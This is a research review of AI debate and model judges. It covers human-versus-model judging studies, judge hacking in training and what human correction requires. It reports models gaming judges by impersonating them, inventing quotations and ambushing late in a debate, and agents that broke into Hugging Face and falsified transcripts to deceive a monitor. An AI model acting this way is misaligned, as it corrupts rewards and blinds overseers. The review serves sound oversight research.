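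Discussion did improve the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (*p* = 0.006). These judges also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement may have come from the mixture of models, the personas or both. A laboratory that had tested only one kind of panel would have wrongly predicted the result in people, expecting discussion to do harm if it had used copies of one model and to help if it had used mixed panels.

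People and models also differed in how well their confidence predicted their accuracy. People who had read a debate were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, and 74.0 per cent of the time when their confidence was at least 75. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0 per cent, but only 27.6 per cent of verdicts met it. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the others to an expert.

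The same rule would have failed with copies of Claude that held a false belief. The usual measure here is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right. In the panel experiments, before any discussion, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with a true belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for those with a false one. The judges with a false belief were more confident when they were wrong, because their confidence mainly followed the belief they had been given.

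People became more confident after reading a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell in every condition, including those where its accuracy improved.

### The same COVID-19 claims before people and models

Carro and colleagues compared average results, which cannot show whether people and models made the same mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared individual verdicts on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reliable and misleading web sources from a prepared collection, but the judges could not open them.

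The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. All 68 judged consultancies, and 51 went on to judge debates, for a total of 448 sessions of each. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultancy.

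The 10-point difference between the two final figures probably exaggerates the benefit of debate. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning in the consultancies, and they had also practised the task. The rise during the debates is better evidence, because it compares the same people before and after.

Model judges were about as accurate as people after a debate. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 70.7 per cent and people 70.1 per cent. Both people and models were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. But the difference was 19 points for Qwen, nearly twice that for people, so an experiment using Qwen in place of people would have overstated the benefit of debate, as experiments with model judges of hidden stories did in 2024.

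The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the sessions that people had judged. It agreed with the person in 67.9 per cent of debates. Two independent judges with these accuracies would agree 58 per cent of the time, so kappa is about 0.24, much closer to Model B in the invented example than to Model A. If the accuracy figures apply to the same sessions, both judges were wrong in 14 per cent of debates, and GPT-4o repeated about 47 per cent of people's errors, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. In consultancies, GPT-4o and the person agreed only 52.2 per cent of the time.

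Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a persona with each participant's age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, to make it more like the person it was replacing. In consultancies, agreement rose from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent. In debates it changed little overall, from 67.9 to 66.1 per cent, but for sceptical participants it fell from 70.4 to 64.8 per cent. Accuracy after a debate rose to 77.3 per cent, or 78.5 per cent when the debaters also knew the persona.

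The personas therefore made GPT-4o a better judge of debates without making it judge more like the participants. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. That would be a reason to replace people, but a judge that outperforms people by 8 points is less useful for predicting what they will do. GPT-4o also reached this accuracy while judging arguments by copies of itself, so there was no ability gap between judge and debaters.

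The study tested agreement against 50 per cent, the rate for a coin toss. A more useful comparison would be how often two people agree about the same debate. If they agree only about 68 per cent of the time, GPT-4o predicts a given person's verdict as well as another person would.

### Rating speeches when there is no right answer

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models agree with people to how well people agree with each other, but on single speeches instead of debates. It used 631 opening speeches, averaging about 614 words, on 76 controversial topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and the rest came from automated or partly automated systems, including IBM's Project Debater. For each speech, 15 people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

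The researchers asked 23 models to rate the same speeches. They used weighted kappa to measure agreement between pairs of people who had rated at least 50 speeches in common, then replaced one person in each pair with a model. Some models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than they agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Among larger models, general ability did not reliably predict how well a model did, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was among those that underperformed.

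The strongest models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-generated speeches. Qwen2.5-72B and people both gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4. Qwen gave speeches written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below people's average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may separate good from bad speeches more sharply, and that averaging over 15 people smooths out extreme ratings.

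This pattern of errors matters less when a judge picks the better of two speeches than when it decides whether a single answer is good enough. Picking a winner requires only the right order, so a model that marks every speech down by the same amount would choose the same winners as people. But lower marks can change whether a speech passes. If the pass mark were 3, people would pass many of the GPT-2 speeches and Qwen would fail most of them.

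The researchers then used the best-performing models to rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and those speeches scored higher than the human experts' speeches. This result relies on the models standing in for people, but the researchers had measured the models' agreement with people on speeches by much older systems. The original raters had never seen a speech as fluent as GPT-4.1's, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether people would also prefer GPT-4.1's speeches.

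## Model judges as the source of reward in training

In most of the experiments so far, the verdicts had no effect on the debaters. In training, each verdict becomes a reward, so the debaters can learn to exploit a judge's recurring mistakes.

### How training finds a judge's errors

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model called the *policy* writes answers, a model judge scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. Kenton and colleagues think RLAIF could become the main way to train models on tasks without an answer key, because one judge can score many kinds of work without engineers designing a separate reward for each.

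The algorithm responds only to the score. Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

average reward = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If the policy gets more answers right, its average reward rises by the increase in *p*, the share of problems it solves, multiplied by (*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Suppose the policy solves 70 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.66, and solving another 10 per cent of the problems would add 0.08. Suppose also that the judge accepts 95 per cent of all solutions, right or wrong, that confidently claim to have been checked. Adding that claim to every solution would raise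 the average reward by 0.29, and is far easier to learn than solving more problems. Once every solution includes the claim, *a* equals *b*, and getting more answers right no longer increases the reward.

This is an example of *judge hacking*, winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues take the term from Voudouris, Witte and Akata, who published a call for solutions to the problem in 2026. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest juries of varied judges as a possible remedy. They also argue that good average performance is not enough, because a judge has to withstand the worst claims an opponent could make. Random errors are less dangerous, because no argument reliably triggers them and they partly cancel out over many verdicts.

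Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model on the grades it gives its own work, with no reference answer to compare against, relies on the false assumption that those grades track correctness.

### Training debaters before 2026

The first training experiments used the hidden stories of QuALITY. Anthropic (2023) described a design in which debaters learn through self-play and the judge learns by judging debates on questions with known answers. The judge evaluates the whole exchange instead of following the dispute to one deciding point. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle, but acknowledged that some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others would perhaps be impossible to settle.

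Samuel Arnesen's team followed up the 2024 experiments on hidden stories in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They first trained a calibrated judge, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. They then trained the debaters with a version of direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. To measure skill, they had each saved version of the debater argue against other versions and counted its wins. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only procedure the team tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

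In both projects, the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The experiments could therefore show that the judge improved, but not that training improved a model's own answers, which is the aim of debate training.

### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a training experiment that measured those answers. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge was *frozen*, meaning that it did not change during training. Each debate on a mathematics problem had four steps:

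1. The policy, acting as proposer, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same policy, acting as critic under a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*.
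4. The learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy.

If five of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.625 and the critic receives 0.375. Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy but does not remove a bias that affects all eight.

The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the gap in ability between policy and judge opened during training. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy with the judge but no critic, and again with a program that checked each final answer against the known one. The run with the program gave an approximate upper limit on performance. In the other runs, the researchers used the known answers only to measure performance, not to set rewards.

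The rule 1 − *r* rewards the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which involved no training, the critic could agree with the proposer and both could win. Under 1 − *r*, the critic loses its reward by agreeing. The default prompt nevertheless told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

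Kenton and colleagues tracked judge hacking with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In this invented example, the policy solves 70 of 100 problems both before and after it learns to hack the judge.

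| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 10 | 27 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.15 |

A developer who saw only the reward would think the policy had greatly improved. Judge accuracy falls by just 9 points, but the MCC falls by more than two thirds.

### What the critic prevented

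In the real training run without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and the policy's answers became less accurate after an early peak. The policy learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions did this by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

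With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this only sometimes won a vote or two and seldom a majority.

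The peak itself was slightly higher with a critic.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| Answer checker | 77.30% |

Kenton and colleagues reported that debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

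The gain is 2.11 points, which is smaller than the percentage suggests. The percentage is also imprecise, because it is the ratio of two small differences and the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.85 per cent, the lower end of its 95 per cent interval, the same gain would be 66 per cent of the gap. The researchers estimated a 0.9987 probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because it treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

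Kenton and colleagues stress that keeping performance at its peak matters more than raising the peak. They could locate each peak only because they had an answer key. A developer without one would not know when to stop, and stopping too late lowers performance far more without a critic. Training with a critic was slower and so took more computing, because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer.

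The researchers do not fully understand why the critic had this effect, but they found that the judge limits what a critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, using the known answers, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its verdict. In the terms used for the earlier code and puzzle experiments, this critic could develop the first half of a usable advantage, the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble using it to improve the judge's verdicts.

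When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, the rewards also overrode that instruction. The proposer's accuracy started much lower but climbed to a similar peak, and by late in training it was solving the problems. But a critic told to deceive a weakened judge kept inventing errors despite the training. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than dishonesty a model has already learned.

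Two other remedies failed. The first showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge even faster. The second made the proposer write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking. So the improvement did not come merely from giving the judge more to compare or a tidier text to read.

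### A weaker judge and a critic without a word limit

The protection the critic provided depended on the strength of the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used the weakened judge described earlier, with no hidden reasoning and only short replies, the critic turned to bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals.

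Rebuttals helped this judge, although they were no more measured than the critiques and also used capitals and accused the critic. With rebuttals, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the policy became nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. An extra round can make up for some weakness in a judge. The team called this only tentative support for longer debates, since neither debater had learned to argue as the team had hoped.

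Even with the ordinary judge, the critic won on almost every problem in preliminary runs without a word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and the judge was biased towards long replies. Model judges of hidden stories had shown the same bias in 2024. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. These limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

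Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players. This makes their main result considerably less encouraging. Adding a critic stopped the proposer from hacking the judge, but the critic also had a reason to hack it. People restrained the critic by imposing a 150-word limit, which may leave it unable to explain a subtle error.

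### Better answers from a judge that was increasingly wrong

Kenton and colleagues discuss a smaller, concurrent experiment that also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics using a frozen, weaker judge. Its critic was unrestrained. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions.

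The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout and ended between that of a proposer trained with no critic and that of one trained on known answers. But in the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

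Answers can improve while the verdicts deteriorate because of how the reward is calculated. The algorithm generated eight debates per problem and favoured solutions that scored above the group's average. Suppose a critic leads the judge to accept only 10 per cent of right solutions and 3 per cent of wrong ones. Most right solutions fail, but they still beat the average more often than wrong ones do, so training still favours them. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* makes the general point that a judge need only be informative on average for the proposer to improve. In Google DeepMind's run without a critic, the judge instead accepted more and more wrong solutions, until being right made little difference to the reward.

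Such a judge may still be good enough to train a proposer, but it would be useless for making final decisions. A developer who used the trained critic and judge to check finished work would get a great many false alarms.

The evidence is also weaker than in the larger study. The published curves came from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' model, the critic made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy.

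Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results partly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they suspect this is why the other team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own policy still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. This may account for some of the difference, but their preliminary runs with the larger models suggest that the limits on the critic matter more, since the critic took over there too when it had no word limit. Speaking last cannot fully explain the difference either, because the critic also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind runs, where the judge held up.

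### Choosing among drafts instead of training

Gould and colleagues chose among drafts instead of training a model because a training run is expensive and hard to analyze afterwards. For each problem, the debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was right. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, this took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per problem.

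The team could then optimise each role separately by calculating what would happen if it submitted the best of *n* random drafts. If the drafts in a pool of *N* are ranked from worst to best, the draft with rank *k* wins with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The top draft of 50 has a 2 per cent chance of selection when *n* is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when *n* is 10. The best solution for the proposer is the one that does best after criticism, and the best critique for the critic is the one that lowers the judge's estimate most.

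The experiment covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone improved accuracy on the puzzles by 20 points. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval, so selecting from even ten drafts was enough to hack the judge. Adding one ordinary critique of each solution removed this effect. Rebuttals further improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Giving the proposer extra thinking time instead of a debate led to lower accuracy than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but higher accuracy on the proofs.

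In the online discussion, a follow-up analysis of the same data helped explain why optimising the critic added so little. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique usually did not. The critic seems to have been useful as a second look at the solution, with competition adding little.

One published example shows why a more effective critique is not always more accurate. In it, a program must give the expected number of moves a walker takes to visit every point in a network, starting at the centre and moving to a random neighbouring point each time. The proposer had guessed a formula from one worked case. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6.

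A weak critique tried this case, also arrived at 6, and said that the formula matched. The judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Gould and colleagues describe this as a successful counterexample, but the correct figure is 5. The first move reaches one neighbour and the second returns to the centre. If *e* is the expected number of moves from there to the other neighbour, then

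*e* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + *e*),

which gives *e* = 3 and a total of 5. The formula was indeed wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but on the strength of a false calculation. It had to answer in one word with no written reasoning, and it probably did not check the sum. A critic could have turned the same judge against a correct formula with an equally confident error.

### Why the three experiments differ

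| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard competition mathematics | Mathematics the model could mostly solve | 28 programming, puzzle and proof problems |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B |
| Method | Training | Training | Choosing among drafts |
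| Length of critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of a critic on answers | Slightly higher peak, which lasted | More accurate with the weaker judge | More accurate on average |
| Main sign of judge hacking with a critic | Little, once word limits applied | Judge rejected many correct solutions | Possible early signs on some tasks |

All three found that a proposer does better with a critic than with a weak judge alone. They disagree about whether the critic must also learn. Gould and colleagues got nearly all the benefit from a critic that never improved. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a frozen critic worked no better than training without one, and concluded that the two roles must learn together.

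The difference in methods probably explains much of this disagreement. Choosing among drafts can only select something the model would already write, and it treats every problem separately. Training can reinforce a trick that the model almost never used at first until the model uses it on every problem, as happened when nearly all solutions came to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic might cope with 50 drafts but fail against a proposer that has been trained against it over thousands of debates.

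Another result from Google DeepMind supports this explanation. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the policy rewarded by the answer checker did much better on those problems than on new ones. The same gap grew only a little for the policy rewarded by the judge. Learning to persuade a judge evidently carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect tricks of this kind.

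All three tested only tasks with definite answers, but developers most need a judge for tasks without them. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions, where no calculation can show that a claim is false.

### What people still did

In these three experiments, models gave every verdict that served as a reward or score. People made most of the decisions that determined what the models judged and what effect their verdicts had.

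| Task | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Selected problems with known answers, usually ones the model could not yet solve reliably |
| Choosing the judge | Picked an existing model and left it unchanged |
| Writing instructions | Wrote the prompts for proposer, critic and judge, including the standard for a right answer |
| Designing the rewards | Decided how verdicts would turn into scores, such as the eight votes and the 1 − *r* rule |
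| Setting limits | Capped the length of arguments and, at Google DeepMind, penalised critics that exceeded the cap |
| Testing | Compared answers with the key, read transcripts and decided which procedures to keep |

The prompts shaped how the debaters behaved at the start, but by the end of the Google DeepMind runs the rewards had largely overridden them. The word limit had a lasting effect because it was part of the reward.

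The researchers added that limit after noticing a failure in progress. Critiques were getting longer and the critic was winning almost every time, which was visible without an answer key. The proposer's hacking was harder to spot from the scores, because reward also rises when training is succeeding. Someone reading the solutions could have noticed the policy impersonating its judge, and Kenton and colleagues did find this in the transcripts, using a partly automated analysis. But they needed the known answers to learn that accuracy had passed its peak.

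## What human correction requires, and whether a model judge removes it

In the training experiments, people wrote the prompts and set the word limits, while models gave every verdict. Whether such a process still contains human correction depends on what the term means. Here it means that a person detects an error and changes the outcome by their own judgment, which requires four conditions:

1. The person sees the matter in dispute as well as the verdict.
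2. The person can detect an error independently of the judge.
3. The person may overrule the verdict.
4. The change reaches the system.

Suppose a company uses debates to decide whether software updates are safe to install. A model judge gives the verdicts and an engineer reviews them. If her screen shows only "safe, 97 per cent", she can't see the matter she is reviewing. If she can see the update and the debate but has no way to check the judge's reasons, she can't detect an error independently. If she can comment on an update but not block it, she can't overrule the judge. And if the update installs itself before her decision arrives, her correction never takes effect.

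If the judge makes the final decision, a human correction must change the resulting action, in this case the installation. If the judge supplies rewards, the correction must change the rewards, the judge or the training procedure. Marking wrong verdicts in a log doesn't correct anything unless someone uses the log to make one of these changes.

The engineer can detect a flaw independently without solving the problem alone. A debater can point out the flaw, as long as the engineer confirms it by some means other than the judge's word, such as running the program.

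She can also detect some errors and still do harm. Suppose every question has two possible answers, so that overruling a wrong verdict always produces the right one. Let *q* be the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, *h* the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer overrules, and *f* the share of right verdicts she overrules. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *q*)*h* − *qf*.

If the judge gets 900 of 1,000 verdicts right, a reviewer who catches half the errors but also overrules a tenth of the right verdicts corrects 50 and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent. To raise accuracy, the reviewer must be more than *q*/(1 − *q*) times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one, where *q* is the share of verdicts the judge gets right. That ratio is nine for this judge and 99 for a judge that is right 99 per cent of the time. Useful correction therefore becomes harder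 as the judge improves, even if the reviewer's ability stays the same. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, though. If installing a dangerous update is much worse than delaying a safe one, blocking updates can be worthwhile at a far lower ratio.

### Approval, liability and the off switch

Approval, legal responsibility and the power to switch a system off can each exist without human correction, though they are easy to confuse with it. For example, a manager who approves 200 verdicts an hour probably doesn't correct any of them.

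People can be legally responsible even when they could not have known better. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company might therefore owe damages for a verdict that none of its staff could have checked. Liability gives the company a reason to arrange for correction, but it does not make anyone able to correct the verdict.

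Switching off a model judge stops its correct verdicts as well as its mistaken ones. A person who only suspects a problem can use the off switch, so it is most valuable when nobody can tell which verdicts are mistaken. But using it leaves the disputed question unanswered.

### Article 14 and meaningful human control

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. *Article 14* applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under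 Annex I.

These duties cover seeing the matter and overruling the verdict fairly well, but the law is weaker on independent detection. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but a wrong verdict with plausible reasons may look like none of these. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires providers to enable this awareness, and describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. An overseer who is aware of the bias may be more careful, but she still needs another way to identify which verdicts are wrong.

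For remote biometric identification, the law also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people can usually compare a face with a photograph themselves, but the same rule would achieve little for a mathematical proof that neither of them could follow.

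Article 14 also concerns oversight while a system is in use. Its wording does not require a person to oversee the verdicts used as rewards during the system's training.

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to explain what such control consists of. They started from a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them, and derived two necessary conditions for an autonomous system:

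- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

They argue that a person's presence "in the loop" is not enough, because that person might only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even someone who can really influence events may lack meaningful control if they cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or do not understand what the system can actually do.

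| Condition of human correction | Article 14 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the matter | Overseers can monitor the system and interpret its output | People need enough information to influence the process |
| Detects errors independently | Overseers can detect anomalies; two people check each biometric match | People need the capacity to respond and a sound grasp of the system's abilities |
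| May overrule | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output | People need real options, though the responsible person may be a designer |
| Change reaches the system | Overseers can reverse an output or stop the system in use | The system responds to people's reasons |

The philosophical account is closer to human correction in what it requires people to understand, but its purpose is different. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes that purpose as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. A model judge could satisfy both of the account's conditions without anyone catching or correcting its mistakes. It might apply its developers' standards faithfully, respond to the facts of each debate, and have a named engineer who answers for the results.

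### Four people beside the same judge

The four conditions give different results for people who all might claim to supervise a model judge.

| Person | Sees the matter | Detects errors independently | May overrule | Change reaches the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every verdict but cannot assess any | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads none but validated the judge on known answers | During the test | During the test | By rejecting the judge | Before use |
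| Wrote the judge's rules | No | No | By changing the rules | In later verdicts |
| Gave past verdicts that trained the judge | In past debates | In past debates | No longer | Only through training |

The person who reads every verdict has the most power to overrule the judge but the least reason to use it. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, reversing a random tenth of its verdicts would lower accuracy to 82 per cent. Someone who cannot tell good verdicts from bad should therefore never overrule one, so their review would slow the process and add a human signature without changing any verdict.

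Validation is a form of human correction, but it corrects only the choice of judge. The tester can see the questions, compare the verdicts with an answer key and reject a judge that fails. Once the judge is in use, she will not notice its errors on new questions. Her result can also go out of date even if the judge stays the same, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge, as Google DeepMind's model did.

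The person who writes a model judge's rules decides what should count as a right answer, which may be the most important human contribution on a question about values. But writing a rule does not correct a judge that misapplies it. Khan and colleagues told their model judges to trust only verified quotations, and the judges sometimes accepted unverified ones anyway. The rule's author can discover such errors only by examining verdicts. If she then rewrites the rule and the new version works, she has corrected the judge.

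A judge trained on past human verdicts is the hardest case, because it may give exactly the verdict a person would have given. Such a judge, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, can preserve people's past decisions, including their mistakes, but it cannot replace a person who looks at a new argument and realises that the earlier verdicts were wrong. The 2018 proposal also included checking the model's verdicts against people's. If developers retrain the model when it disagrees with people for bad reasons, those checks provide human correction, which carries over into the model's later verdicts.

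### The argument that only trust remains

A critic of model judges could grant all this and still argue that human correction disappears where people need it most:

1. The model gives the verdicts.
2. People cannot check those verdicts on the questions that matter most.
3. Validation covers only questions that people can answer.
4. On the questions that matter most, people therefore defer to the model.

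A model judge gives the verdicts by definition, but the procedure that produces them is also worth correcting. One verdict has little effect on a training run, whereas a change to the procedure affects every later reward. When Kenton and colleagues set word limits for a critic that was winning too often, they had seen the problem, recognised it without the judge's help, and had the authority to change the rewards. All four conditions for correction held, although nobody reversed a verdict.

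The objection is much weaker when the model makes the final decision, because improving the procedure after a dangerous update has been installed may protect the next customer but is too late to protect the one who already has the update.

### Unable to check, or too busy

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation as an example of work that people cannot check. A reader who does not understand the science or its implications can give little useful feedback without help from an AI system.

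Debate was supposed to provide that help, and human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were usually right about stories they could not read. If people cannot check a model judge's verdicts even after reading the debate, then debate with human judges fails on those questions. A sceptic about debate can accept this, but a developer who replaces people with a model because people cannot judge well enough, and still expects debate to work for the reasons given in 2018, needs to explain why those reasons still apply.

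The obstacle to human correction is often time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators from METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they had to rely heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" for the analysis.

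The investigators depended on models to tell them what had happened, much as a supervisor would depend on a model judge, although this was not a debate. They could have understood many of the passages they had no time to read. They also made corrections. For example, they found that their automated classifier was especially bad at telling attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. On their last visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name.

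Other errors may have survived. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects METR's own warnings, including that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation. METR also warned that its methods were not robust to deliberate deception by the analysis agents.

Even someone who read the original transcripts could not be sure of seeing what the agents had done. Some of the agents under investigation had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found small-scale instances of this in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents had developed the method to deceive a model that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

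A person with little time may read only the judge's verdict and reasons. This puts her in nearly the same position as the judge in a consultancy, who hears from a single AI adviser. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who questioned such an adviser became much more confident but no more accurate, while those who read a debate became more accurate.

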